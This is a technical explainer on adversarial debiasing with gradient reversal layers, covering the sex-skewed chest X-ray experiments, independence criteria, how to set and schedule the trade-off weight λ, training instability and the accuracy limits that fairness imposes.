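# Adversarial debiasing with a gradient reversal layer: choosing the trade-off weight and the risk of learning inverted correlations

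## What is adversarial debiasing meant to do?

Adversarial debiasing trains a neural network to do its task without relying on information that helps on the training data but should not count, such as a patient's sex or the make of a scanner. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the unwanted information from what the first network has computed, and the first network is penalized when the adversary succeeds. Many versions connect the two with a gradient reversal layer, which flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the first network. The method dates from the mid-2010s, and researchers now apply it to medical images, hiring, education and particle physics.

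### Lungs, and the patient's sex

Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, built a case in which the trouble is easy to see. They took CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, and trained a network to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. They picked the training images so that disease and sex went together:

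| | Healthy | Pleural effusion | Share with effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10,400 | 546 | 5% |
| Men | 546 | 10,400 | 95% |

Sex alone predicts the diagnosis correctly for 95% of these patients. An ordinary classifier learns by lowering its average error on the training images, and that error is the same whether a correct prediction comes from fluid in the chest or the outline of a breast. Using sex is even the correct policy as long as future patients resemble the training set. For example, the odds of effusion for a woman in the training data are about 1 to 19. If her lungs show signs that are five times as common with effusion as without it, a model that combines the two pieces of evidence properly arrives at odds of 5 to 19, a probability of about 21%, and classifies her as healthy.

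The baseline network performed worse when the link between sex and disease changed. Müller and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one (100% is perfect, 50% is guessing). The baseline network reached 98.5% on a matched test set, where the link was the same as in training, and 80.5% on an uncorrelated set, where there was no link. On a reversed set, where most of the sick patients were women, it reached 45.8%, slightly worse than guessing.

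That baseline also had an output for predicting sex, attached to a separate part of the network, which may have made sex easier to pick up. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, used no such output and still found the effect. Sex and diagnosis were perfectly correlated in their training data and uncorrelated in their test data. Compared with networks trained on unskewed data, AUROC fell from 81 to 66 for heart failure at one hospital. For pneumonia, it fell from 78 to 53 on one public collection and from 82 to 63 on another.

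Both experiments use artificial and rather extreme skews, but large gaps between groups also appear in broader evaluations. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) reports an average gap in error rates of 15.4% between eight groups of CheXpert patients, defined by age, sex and ethnicity, after ordinary training. The model's use of sex or age as a shortcut is only one possible cause of such a gap.

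An X-ray has no sex column to delete, but a network can still infer the patient's sex from the image. When Jabbour and colleagues trained networks to do this, AUROC was 96 on the hospital's images and 100, after rounding, on both public collections. Heat maps of the regions that drove the prediction highlighted breast tissue and the shoulder blades.

Even when the protected attribute has its own column, deleting that column does not remove the information, because other columns carry it too. Raff and Sylvester (2018), in *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination*, call this remedy by its standard name, "fairness through unawareness", and reject it for this reason. The same problem occurs in CVs. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, took 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles and compared the original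 biographies with versions that had names, pronouns and titles removed. A classifier could tell men from women with 96.9% to 99.5% accuracy on the originals and 74.5% to 80.2% on the scrubbed versions, depending on which language model had turned the text into numbers.

### The parts, and two kinds of independence

Here x is the input (the X-ray), y is the task label (effusion or not), and b is the nuisance label (sex), which the prediction should not depend on. Someone has to decide that b is a nuisance, because this can't be determined from the data, and that decision can be wrong. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so removing information about sex or skin tone may make a clinical model worse.

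The main network has an encoder, which turns x into a representation z (a list of numbers), and a task head, which predicts y from z. The adversary is another network that predicts b, also from z in the basic design. It is trained to predict b as accurately as possible, while the reversed gradient trains the encoder to make those predictions worse. The adversarial weight λ sets the strength of the reversed gradient relative to the main task's gradient.

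In Müller and colleagues' experiment, an adversary of this kind lowered the score on the matched set from 98.5 to 95.5, but raised it from 80.5 to 84.9 on the uncorrelated set and from 45.8 to 67.4 on the reversed set. So the network still relied on sex, but less than before. Repeating the images from the two rare cells of the table during training, without an adversary, gave higher scores on both the uncorrelated set (90.0) and the reversed set (79.8).

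"Does not depend on b" has two common meanings. Under marginal independence, the prediction ŷ carries no information about b, so the model flags the same share of men as of women. The fairness literature calls this demographic parity. Under conditional independence, the model must flag sick men at the same rate as sick women, and healthy men at the same rate as healthy women. For predictions, this is called equalized odds.

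The two readings can conflict, as the table of X-rays shows. A perfect classifier, which flags exactly the sick, satisfies conditional independence because it never errs for either sex. But it flags 5% of the women and 95% of the men, which is far from marginal independence. If the classifier must instead flag half of each sex, its error rates differ between the sexes even when it chooses whom to flag as well as it can. It flags 5,473 women, of whom only 546 are sick, so 47% of healthy women get a false alarm. It also flags 5,473 men, all of them sick, so no healthy man gets one.

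A line of algebra shows that this is no quirk of the numbers. Let $\pi_b$ be the share of group b that is sick. Suppose conditional independence holds, so that both groups have the same rate t of flags among the sick and the same rate f among the healthy. Then

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid b) = t\,\pi_b + f\,(1-\pi_b),$$

and the difference between the two groups is $(t-f)(\pi_1-\pi_0)$. Marginal independence needs this to be zero. Either the groups have the same base rate, or t equals f, in which case the model flags the sick no more often than the healthy and is useless.

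The same conflict is milder when the groups' base rates are closer. The Adult census data are a standard benchmark for predicting who earns more than $50,000, and 30.6% of the men and about 11% of the women in them do. A perfect predictor would therefore place men in the high-income group more often than women, by about 20 percentage points. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary network on these data and got a gap of 19 points.

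Beutel and colleagues made explicit that the kind of independence the method aims at depends on which cases the adversary trains on. Training it on every case pushes towards marginal independence, while training it only on cases with one value of y, such as the high earners, pushes towards independence among those cases alone. The choice matters a great deal for the X-rays, because diagnosis and sex nearly coincide in this training set. A representation that held only the true diagnosis would still reveal the patient's sex 95% of the time. An adversary that trains on every case therefore goes on penalising the encoder for representing the diagnosis, even after the last trace of breast tissue and bone has gone.

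### Where the adversary sits

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* to solve a related problem. They had many labelled images of one kind, such as synthetic ones, and wanted a classifier that would work on unlabelled real photographs. In their setting, b was the collection an image came from. They reasoned that if a classifier cannot predict b from z, a task head that works on one collection should also work on the other.

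Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, saw that the adversary could predict a protected attribute, such as gender, instead of the collection. They alternated between training the adversary and the rest of the model, without a reversal layer. Beutel and colleagues then used the layer for fairness. They found that in most cases as few as 500 examples with a known protected attribute, 1.5% of the training data, had a significant effect on the fairness measures. This is useful when data on people's gender or race is hard to obtain.

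In all of this work, the adversary predicts b from the representation z. If z is independent of b, so is everything computed from z alone. Edwards and Storkey imagined one party removing b from the representation and another building models on it. The drawback is that this requirement is strict. If z still contains the patient's sex but the task head doesn't use it, the adversary penalises the encoder even though the predictions are fine.

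Giving the adversary only the model's prediction removes that objection. *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer, 2016) did this for particle physics, where physicists want a classifier score whose distribution doesn't change when some poorly known feature of the experiment does. One of the paper's examples is pile-up, the debris of other collisions in the same recording. The paper also allowed b to be continuous, where earlier work had mostly used two categories. A later review, *Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High Energy Physics* (2020), credits it with the first adversarial method for that field's systematic uncertainties.

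*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) applied the output adversary to fairness. The adversary receives the model's graded score, because a yes-or-no output would block the gradient. For demographic parity, it receives only this score. For equalized odds, it also receives the true label y, so the model is penalised only for what its prediction reveals about b beyond what y already reveals.

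*Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee, 2018) uses a rather different design, without b, for models that answer questions about pictures. Such models can learn to rely on the wording of the question, for instance answering "tennis" to nearly any question that begins "What sport", whatever the picture shows. Nobody has a label for that kind of bias, so the adversary predicts the answer, y, from the encoded question without the image, and the reversed gradient goes into the question encoder. This is a bias-only adversary, meaning one that predicts the task label from a part of the input that should not be enough to determine it. The X-ray equivalent would be an adversary that diagnoses effusion from the shoulders alone.

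The difficulty is that the question legitimately narrows down the answer, so the prediction should depend on some of the information the adversary uses. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report that a large λ removes even the information that a question beginning "What color" should be answered with a colour. With the other designs, one can at least argue that b should play no part in the prediction.

Adversarial debiasing is still in use, with mixed results. In hiring, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys checked how many of the 100 best-qualified candidates a model placed in its own top 100, separately for men and women. Gradient reversal on the original biographies narrowed the gap between the sexes for all nine language models, in one case from 0.55 to 0.21, but scrubbing the text narrowed it further in most cases. In education, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, attached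 a reversal layer to models that predict whether a student will answer the next exercise correctly. At full strength the adversary did no better than chance, but the gap in how well the models served different groups of students was almost as large as before.

In medical imaging, *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) reports that an adversarial model reduced sex bias when most of the training patients were women, but was less effective with other mixes of men and women. For chest X-rays, *AdFair-CLIP* (2025) adds an adversary to models that learn from images and text together, while *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) uses adversarial training as one of the established baselines for a technique that needs less compute. *FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026) extends adversarial debiasing from predictions to decisions about which treatment a person should get, and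 adds a second penalty on the output because adversarial training can be unstable.

### How hard to push, and which way the model goes

Every design requires a choice of λ. When λ is zero, the adversary has no effect on the encoder and the network trains as usual. At the other extreme, as Edwards and Storkey note, the encoder can trivially defeat the adversary by producing a constant representation, which contains no information about b but also none about y. A good value, if there is one, lies in between, and it is far from obvious how strong the penalty should be or what measurement would show that it is right.

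A separate worry is whether debiasing reverses the correlation between the prediction and the group. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example with two inputs, a person's group r and a noisy measurement u that tends to be higher in group 1. Ordinary training gives each input a weight of about 0.7. Deleting r would not help, because u still contains information about the group. Adversarial training for demographic parity gives weights of about 0.6 on u and −0.6 on r. The negative weight is correct because it cancels the group information in u, making the prediction independent of r.

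But a network that can learn a negative weight can presumably learn one that is too large. The X-ray classifier would then flag women more often than men, even though nearly all the sick patients in its training data were men. This inverted correlation would replace one bias with its opposite. Whether too strong a penalty has this effect on trained networks is harder to establish than the toy example suggests.

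## How does gradient reversal work, and what does the weight multiply?

Gradient reversal looks for an encoder whose output z is useful for the task and useless to the adversary. Write $\theta_e$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_b$ for the parameters (the adjustable numbers) of the encoder, the task head and the adversary, and $L_y$ and $L_b$ for the losses, or average errors, of the two heads. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, the average of $-\log q$, where q is the probability the head gave to the correct answer. Ganin and Lempitsky put the aim into one expression:

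$$\min_{\theta_e,\,\theta_y}\;\max_{\theta_b}\;\; L_y(\theta_e,\theta_y)-\lambda\,L_b(\theta_e,\theta_b).$$

The adversary controls only $\theta_b$. Because of the minus sign, it maximises the expression by minimising its own loss. The encoder must raise that same loss while lowering the task loss. Ordinary training lowers one loss for all parameters at once, so it can't do this without some trick.

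### One training step

In a batch of chest X-rays, for example, each image is labelled with a diagnosis and the patient's sex. The forward pass produces z for each image and, from z, a probability of effusion and a probability that the patient is a woman. The reversal layer sits between z and the adversary and passes z through unchanged. The program then computes the two losses and adds them.

The backward pass runs from the losses towards the input. It works out a gradient for every parameter, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The adversary's parameters receive the ordinary gradient of $L_b$, because the backward pass gets to them before it gets to the reversal layer. The layer then multiplies what passes through it by $-\lambda$, and the encoder receives the result on top of the task gradient. Finally, each parameter takes a small step against the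 gradient it received, with the learning rate μ setting the length of the step:

$$\theta_e \leftarrow \theta_e-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_e}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_b}{\partial\theta_e}\right),\qquad \theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y-\mu\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_y},\qquad \theta_b \leftarrow \theta_b-\mu\frac{\partial L_b}{\partial\theta_b}.$$

Only the sign in the first update separates this method from ordinary multi-task learning. With a plus sign, the encoder would learn to make sex easier to predict from its output. Gradient reversal became popular partly because the layer takes a few lines of code, has no parameters to learn and works with any standard training software.

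The reversal layer leaves its input unchanged but reverses the gradient. No real function does both, because a function that leaves its input unchanged has a derivative of 1, so Ganin and Lempitsky call the layer a "pseudo-function". The signs are easy to get wrong. The program must add the two losses, because the layer already supplies the minus sign. The combined formula in Ganin and colleagues' longer account, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), has a second minus sign before the adversary's loss. Coding that formula literally would train the encoder to help the adversary and train the adversary to make wrong predictions. The parameter updates in the same paper have the right signs.

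Now follow a single encoder parameter. Suppose its task gradient is 0.4 and its adversary gradient is 0.3. Both are positive, so lowering the parameter would help both heads, as it might if the parameter blurred the image. The net gradient is

$$0.4-0.3\lambda.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter decreases by 0.04 when λ is 0 and by 0.01 when λ is 1. At λ = 4/3 it does not change. At λ = 2 it increases by 0.02, and both predictions get worse.

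The value of λ at which the update changes direction differs between parameters, so 4/3 is not a threshold for the whole model. A parameter with gradients of 0.4 and 0.05 changes direction only above λ = 8. One with gradients of 0.4 and −0.3 never does, because the same update lowers the task loss and raises the adversary's loss. The gradients and thresholds also change from batch to batch, and the adversary's gradient tends to shrink as z loses information about b.

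### Why not train the network to be wrong?

Raff and Sylvester explain why we can't use the seemingly simpler method of attaching an output for sex and training the whole network, output included, to get it wrong. The encoder can learn to recognise sex perfectly while the last layer swaps the answers, giving "man" for every woman and "woman" for every man. This produces the very large loss that the training aims for, but z still contains full information about the patient's sex, and the task head can use all of it. Raff and Sylvester call this throwing the game, because the network uses the right answers to produce wrong ones reliably.

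Gradient reversal blocks this because the adversary's own parameters always train towards the correct answer. If its last layer began predicting each sex as the other, the next updates would correct it. The encoder can keep the adversary's loss high only by leaving b out of z or by storing it in a form that this adversary can't decode.

Swapped labels can still be safe if only the encoder trains on them. Ganin and Lempitsky describe this variant in an appendix. The adversary learns from the true labels, while the encoder is trained to lower the adversary's loss on swapped labels. The encoder's gradient has the same direction as with gradient reversal but a different size. If the adversary gives 99% probability to the correct sex, the gradient with respect to its output score has size 0.01 with reversal and 0.99 with swapped labels. At 50%, the two are equal. Swapping should therefore help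 early in training, when b is still easy to predict from z, but Ganin and Lempitsky saw no significant improvement from it.

### Two places for the weight

Papers disagree on where to put λ. Some multiply the adversary's loss by it, and others put it inside the reversal layer. Let w be the weight on the loss and ρ the factor in the layer. The encoder then receives

$$\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_e}-w\rho\,\frac{\partial L_b}{\partial\theta_e},$$

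while the adversary's own parameters receive $w\,\partial L_b/\partial\theta_b$. So the encoder feels the product wρ, which is the adversarial weight λ, and the adversary feels only w.

Ganin and Lempitsky put λ in the layer, as does *Toward Equitable Recovery* (2025), which describes a model for prioritising flood aid in Bangladesh. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys apply it to the loss instead and fix the layer's factor at 1. Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, use both weights and report them separately. They found a best setting for each of two versions of a dataset.

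| | w (on the loss) | ρ (in the layer) | Encoder feels wρ | Adversary feels w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganin and Lempitsky | 1 | λ | λ | 1 |
| Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys | λ | 1 | λ | λ |
| Raff and Sylvester | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Grand and Belinkov, version 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Grand and Belinkov, version 2 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Setting either weight to zero turns the debiasing off. The adversary learns nothing when w = 0, but when ρ = 0 it learns normally without influencing the encoder, so it measures how much an ordinary encoder reveals. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* includes an adversary of this second kind in one comparison.

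Ambiguous notation can still make a result hard to reproduce. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, train a hate-speech classifier with a weight of 0.5 on the adversary's loss and also write a λ in the reversal layer. If λ is the same 0.5, the reversed gradient reaches the encoder multiplied by 0.25. If the layer only flips the sign, the multiplier is 0.5.

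### What else changes the effective weight

Even the product wρ doesn't fully determine how strongly the adversary influences training, because it multiplies a gradient whose size depends on other choices, such as the scale of the losses. *Toward Equitable Recovery* predicts flood damage with a squared error and the protected attribute with cross-entropy. If the unit of damage became 1,000 times larger, the task loss would fall by a factor of a million, and the adversary's loss would dominate with λ unchanged. Averaging has a smaller effect in Ganin and colleagues' longer paper, which averages the adversary's loss over each of the two image collections and adds the averages. With collections of equal size, this gives twice the average over all images, so λ = 1 in the paper corresponds to λ = 2 in a program that takes one average.

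Under plain gradient descent, the adversary moves by μw times its gradient, so multiplying w by ten has the same effect on it as multiplying its learning rate μ by ten. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses learning rates of 0.0001 for the encoder and 0.0005 for the adversary. A higher learning rate for the adversary doesn't change λ, but it helps the adversary keep up with the encoder, so the reversed gradient is more likely to concern information that z still holds. Updating the adversary several times for each encoder step has a similar effect. Grand and Belinkov kept the learning rate fixed throughout training to avoid a mismatch in scale between the main model and the adversary. This lowered the ordinary model's performance by 1.1% but made adversarial training much more stable.

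Many of these studies use Adam or a variant of it, so part of the reasoning about w no longer applies. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running measure of how large that parameter's recent gradients were. If every gradient is 100 times larger, so is the divisor, and the step stays the same. *Adam* (2014) lists this as an advantage of the method. *Unit Scaling* (2023) notes that for this to hold exactly, the scale must be constant throughout training and the small constant that Adam adds to the divisor must be zero. In practice that constant is tiny, so a fixed w hardly affects the adversary's own steps.

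The encoder is different because its two gradients are added before Adam divides. λ still matters because it sets their ratio, but the overall length of the sum does not. This probably explains part of a surprising result from Raff and Sylvester, who used Adam and report that any λ from 50 to 2,000 works equally well. For the parameter with a task gradient of 0.4 and an adversary gradient of 0.3, the net gradient is −29.6 at λ = 100 and −599.6 at λ = 2,000. Plain gradient descent would take a step 20 times longer in the second case. Adam would take nearly the same step in both, since the reversed gradient already outweighs the task gradient 75 to 1 at λ = 100.

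The encoder can still learn the task with such a large λ, because the adversary's gradient can become very small when the adversary does no better than chance. If that gradient falls from 0.3 to 0.003, the net gradient at λ = 100 is 0.4 − 100 × 0.003 = 0.1, and the parameter again moves in the direction that lowers the task loss.

The encoder weights of 0.001 and 100 in the table differ by a factor of 100,000, but Raff and Sylvester's adversary did not necessarily affect its encoder 100,000 times as strongly. That adversary predicts a protected attribute such as race, from a small network on tabular data. Grand and Belinkov's bias-only adversary predicts the answer to a question about a picture, so its gradient conflicts with the task much more directly. A fair comparison would need the sizes of the task gradient and the weighted adversary gradient that reach each encoder, which can't be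 determined from the two values of λ.

### Raising the weight during training

At the start of training, the adversary's parameters are random and so is the gradient it sends back. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore start at λ = 0 and raise it with the schedule

$$\lambda(p)=\frac{2}{1+\exp(-10p)}-1,$$

where p is the share of training completed. They did not tune the 10. The learning rate falls at the same time, from 0.01 according to $0.01/(1+10p)^{0.75}$, and the absolute strength of the reversed push depends on both:

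| Share of training, p | λ(p) | Learning rate | λ × learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.0059 | 0.0027 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.0044 | 0.0033 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |

λ warms up quickly, passing one half after 11% of training and coming close to 1 by the midpoint. For a gradient of constant size, the reversed update is largest about a fifth of the way through training and then shrinks, even though λ never decreases.

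*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* applies the schedule only to the encoder. The adversary keeps a weight of 1 throughout, so that it trains as fast as the task head. The schedule therefore belongs in ρ, not in w. A program that puts λ(p) on the loss and uses plain gradient descent also slows the adversary down at the start, when it has the most to learn. Adam would largely offset this slowdown, but not completely, because a rising weight violates the condition of constant scale.

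Grand and Belinkov use a more cautious schedule, which keeps the reversal factor at zero for a number of steps and then increases it linearly to its final value. On the second version of their dataset, the best delay was 2,000 steps and the best length for the increase was 4,000, in runs of 16,000 steps.

Zhang and colleagues instead let the weight grow without limit. They set it to $\sqrt{t}$ at step t, which reaches 100 after 10,000 steps, and shrank the main model's learning rate in proportion to 1/t so that the product of the two still went to zero. Their models were supposed to reach equalized odds but often ended up closer to demographic parity, so they tried the growing weight, which helped.

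### Removing the part of the task gradient that helps the adversary

Plain reversal adds up two gradients, and the sum can still help the adversary. At λ = 1 the example parameter moved down by 0.01, which lowers the adversary's loss. Zhang and colleagues add a term to prevent this. Let g be the gradient of the task loss and h the gradient of the adversary's loss, each taken over all parameters of the main model. The model then steps against

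$$g-\mathrm{proj}_h\,g-\alpha h,\qquad \mathrm{proj}_h\,g=\frac{g\cdot h}{h\cdot h}\,h,$$

where α plays the role of λ. The projection $\mathrm{proj}_h\,g$ is the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. Subtracting it leaves only the part at right angles to h, which has no immediate effect on the adversary's loss.

Suppose the model has two parameters, with g = (0.4, 0.2) and h = (0.3, 0). The projection is (0.4, 0), so the update direction is (−0.3α, 0.2). Plain reversal gives (0.4 − 0.3α, 0.2). The second component is the same in both, but with the projection removed, the first parameter moves against the adversary for every positive α, whereas plain reversal requires α above 4/3. The α term is still necessary because without it the model would never actively hurt the adversary, and Zhang and colleagues expect that random variation between batches would end up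 helping it.

The projection removes the part of g along h even when that part points against h, which is more than its purpose requires. If g were (−0.4, 0.2), learning the task would already increase the adversary's loss, and plain reversal would give −0.4 − 0.3α for the first parameter. The projection removes the useful −0.4. One could apply it only when g and h point in similar directions, but the published formula doesn't.

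Zhang and colleagues also prove that their method reaches the chosen kind of independence, under strong assumptions. The adversary's loss must be smooth, convex in the adversary's parameters and concave in the main model's. Roughly, this means that neither model can get stuck where small steps stop helping but a better solution exists elsewhere. The main model must be able to give the same output for every input, and the adversary must be able to make predictions without using that output. Both models must also converge to fixed parameter values.

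The adversary has converged, so it does at least as well as it would by ignoring the prediction. The main model has also converged, so it can't raise the adversary's loss by switching to a constant output. The adversary therefore gains nothing from seeing the prediction. If it is also the best possible adversary, and still does no better than a guess based only on the group sizes, then the prediction is independent of b.

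Zhang and colleagues concede in a footnote that most uses of neural networks don't meet these assumptions. I think the larger gap is that the proof assumes convergence, which users struggle to get. Zhang and colleagues also call the training "touchy" in the same paper and warn that bad settings make it diverge quickly.

### The ideal equilibrium

At the ideal equilibrium, even the best possible adversary using z predicts b no better than guessing from the group sizes. Its loss then equals the entropy of b, which measures how uncertain b is before anyone looks at the input. Half the patients in the X-ray training set are women, so the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). For an adversary that also sees the true diagnosis, as equalized odds requires, the target loss is only 0.20 nats, because the diagnosis alone correctly predicts the sex of 95% of these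 patients.

Dang and colleagues made this check on their models of student learning. On one dataset the groups were unequal in size, so chance level was 0.536, which corresponds to a split of about 23 to 77. At λ = 1, the adversary's final loss was within 0.005 of chance level. They also confirmed that the adversary could learn, since a broken adversary would produce the same result as a successful encoder. At λ = 0.1, on another dataset, its loss with one type of model fell to 0.666 against a chance level of 0.692.

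The task loss also has an ideal value, which is the uncertainty about y that remains once x is known. Louppe and colleagues show that if the whole objective reaches its ideal value, the classifier is both as accurate as possible and independent of the nuisance b. In that case, the adversary only selects one of several equally accurate classifiers. But such a classifier may not exist, because b can affect which answer is right. If none exists, λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and independence.

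### Why training may circle the equilibrium

Even when an equilibrium exists, gradient steps may not reach it. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, study this in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where one network produces fake data and another learns to tell it from real data. Their simplest model has one parameter on each side, and it carries over to debiasing. Let s be the difference between men and women in z, and a the coefficient with which the adversary turns z into a guess about sex. Leave out the task. In a linear version with steps of size 0.5, the encoder subtracts 0.5a from s while the adversary adds 0.5s to a:

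| Step | Group difference s | Adversary's coefficient a | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 1.40 |
| 4 | −0.44 | 1.50 | 1.56 |
| 5 | −1.19 | 1.28 | 1.75 |

The equilibrium is at s = 0 and a = 0. By step 3 the group difference is almost gone, but the adversary's coefficient has kept growing, so the next step pushes s past zero. The adversary then has to reverse the sign of its coefficient, and s overshoots again in the opposite direction.

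Mescheder and colleagues prove that with infinitely small steps, the two parameters circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. When both sides step simultaneously, they spiral outwards at any learning rate. Gradient reversal normally updates both sides simultaneously, since all updates come from one backward pass. When the sides take turns, the parameters stay in a stable cycle if the steps are small enough. Extra adversary steps don't help in this model, because taking four per encoder step has the same effect on stability as doubling the learning rate.

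The two weights affect the circling differently. With w and ρ included, the encoder's steps scale with wρ and the adversary's with w, so under plain gradient descent the rotation speed is proportional to $w\sqrt{\rho}$. The settings w = 10, ρ = 0.1 and w = 0.1, ρ = 10 both give λ = 1, but the rotation is ten times faster with the first.

Unlike this toy model, real networks also have forces that pull them towards an equilibrium. *Domain Adversarial Training* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) treats gradient reversal as a game between three players: the encoder, the task head and the adversary. It defines a solution as a local Nash equilibrium, a point where no player can lower its own loss by slightly changing its own parameters. Close to a well-behaved equilibrium of this kind, infinitely small steps converge, but steps of finite size converge only if the learning rate is low enough. The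 maximum learning rate that allows convergence falls as the rotation gets stronger relative to the pull.

When the rotation is strong, the largest learning rate that still converges is roughly twice the pull divided by the square of the rotation. In the paper's worked example, the pull has strength 3 and the rotation about 99. The paper prints a limit of 0.0062 for this case, but its formula gives 0.0006. If the pull stays the same, doubling λ in the reversal layer halves this limit.

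Acuna and colleagues also compared optimisers when adapting from one handwritten digit dataset to another. Adam was the least stable and diverged at learning rates above 0.001, though its rates aren't on the same scale as those of plain gradient descent. They recommend computing the gradient at the current point and again after a trial step, then moving by the average. On a harder test, from synthetic images to real photographs, this raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8%. Another remedy is to penalise the adversary when its output changes too steeply with its input. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) proves that, with a newer GAN loss, the one-parameter model circles without such a penalty but converges with it if it starts near the equilibrium and the learning rate is small.

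If training does circle, the result depends on when it stops. At step 3 in the table, the encoder looks nearly free of group information, but two steps later the difference is larger than at the start and has the opposite sign. Raff and Sylvester trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and kept the model from the epoch with the smallest gap between groups on a validation set. A procedure like that can produce a good final model even if training never settled.

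## How much accuracy does invariance cost?

Making a prediction independent of b can make it less accurate, because b may carry real information about y. For marginal independence, some of this loss is unavoidable whenever the groups have different base rates (shares of cases with y = 1). The rest depends on λ, how well training goes and the test data, and it can be a gain instead of a loss.

### A floor under the errors

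Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved how large the unavoidable part is. Let $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$ be the error rates in the two groups and $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ their base rates. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, then

$$\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1\;\ge\;|\pi_1-\pi_0|.$$

The proof is short. Let $r_b$ be the share of group b that the classifier flags. This share can differ from the base rate only through errors. If the classifier flags 20% of a group in which 15% are positive, at least 5% of the group are false alarms. If it flags 10%, at least 5% are misses. So $|r_b-\pi_b|\le\varepsilon_b$ in each group. Under demographic parity both groups have the same r, and therefore

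$$|\pi_1-\pi_0|\;\le\;|\pi_1-r|+|r-\pi_0|\;\le\;\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_0.$$

The argument never mentions an adversary or λ, so the floor holds for every method that reaches demographic parity, however much data it has.

For the chest X-rays of the first section, with base rates of 5% and 95%, the floor is 0.90. The classifier that flagged half of each sex made 4,927 errors among 10,946 women and as many among the men, an error rate of 45% for each sex. The two rates add up to 0.90, so no classifier with demographic parity can do better. The same constraint limits AUROC. If the scores had the same distribution for both sexes, even a perfect ranking within each sex would give an AUROC of only about 59.5% on the matched test set. The adversarially trained network in Müller and colleagues' experiment reached 95.5% on that set, so its scores must have been far from marginally independent of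 sex.

The Adult income data are less extreme. In Zhao and Gordon's version, which has 45,222 people, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earn at least $50,000. (The 30.6% for men quoted earlier presumably comes from a version with slightly different rows.) The floor is 0.310 − 0.113 = 0.197, so at least one sex must have an error rate of at least half that, or 9.85%. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) also states this consequence.

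How much overall accuracy is lost depends on which group is misclassified. A classifier with access to everyone's income that must satisfy demographic parity could flag 31.0% of each sex. It would then make no errors about men but would wrongly flag 19.7% of the women. Women make up 32.7% of the data, so the overall error would be 0.327 × 0.197, or 6.4%. If it flagged 11.3% of each sex instead, it would wrongly leave 19.7% of the men unflagged. Men make up the other 67.3% of the data, so the overall error would be 13.3%. Both options meet the floor exactly.

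The 6.4% is the lowest overall error that parity allows on these data. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) proves a more general bound that also covers numerical predictions, such as flood damage in dollars. In this bound, the overall error is at least the smaller group's share of the population times the distance between the two groups' distributions of y.

Trained models rarely reach exact parity. If the flagged shares differ by Δ, the same proof gives a lower floor, $|\pi_1-\pi_0|-\Delta$. Zhao and Gordon also prove a version for the representation z that replaces Δ with the total variation distance d, which is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability that z falls in any given set of values.

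That version connects the floor to the adversary's accuracy. With both groups weighted equally, the best possible adversary has an accuracy of (1 + d)/2. If that accuracy is 55% on the Adult data, then d is 0.10, and the error rates on the two groups must sum to at least 0.097 for any task head built on z. The calculation needs the best possible adversary because a weaker one would make d look too small.

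### When the base rates are equal

When the groups have equal base rates, the lower bound on lost accuracy is zero, because a perfect classifier flags the same share of each group and so satisfies demographic parity.

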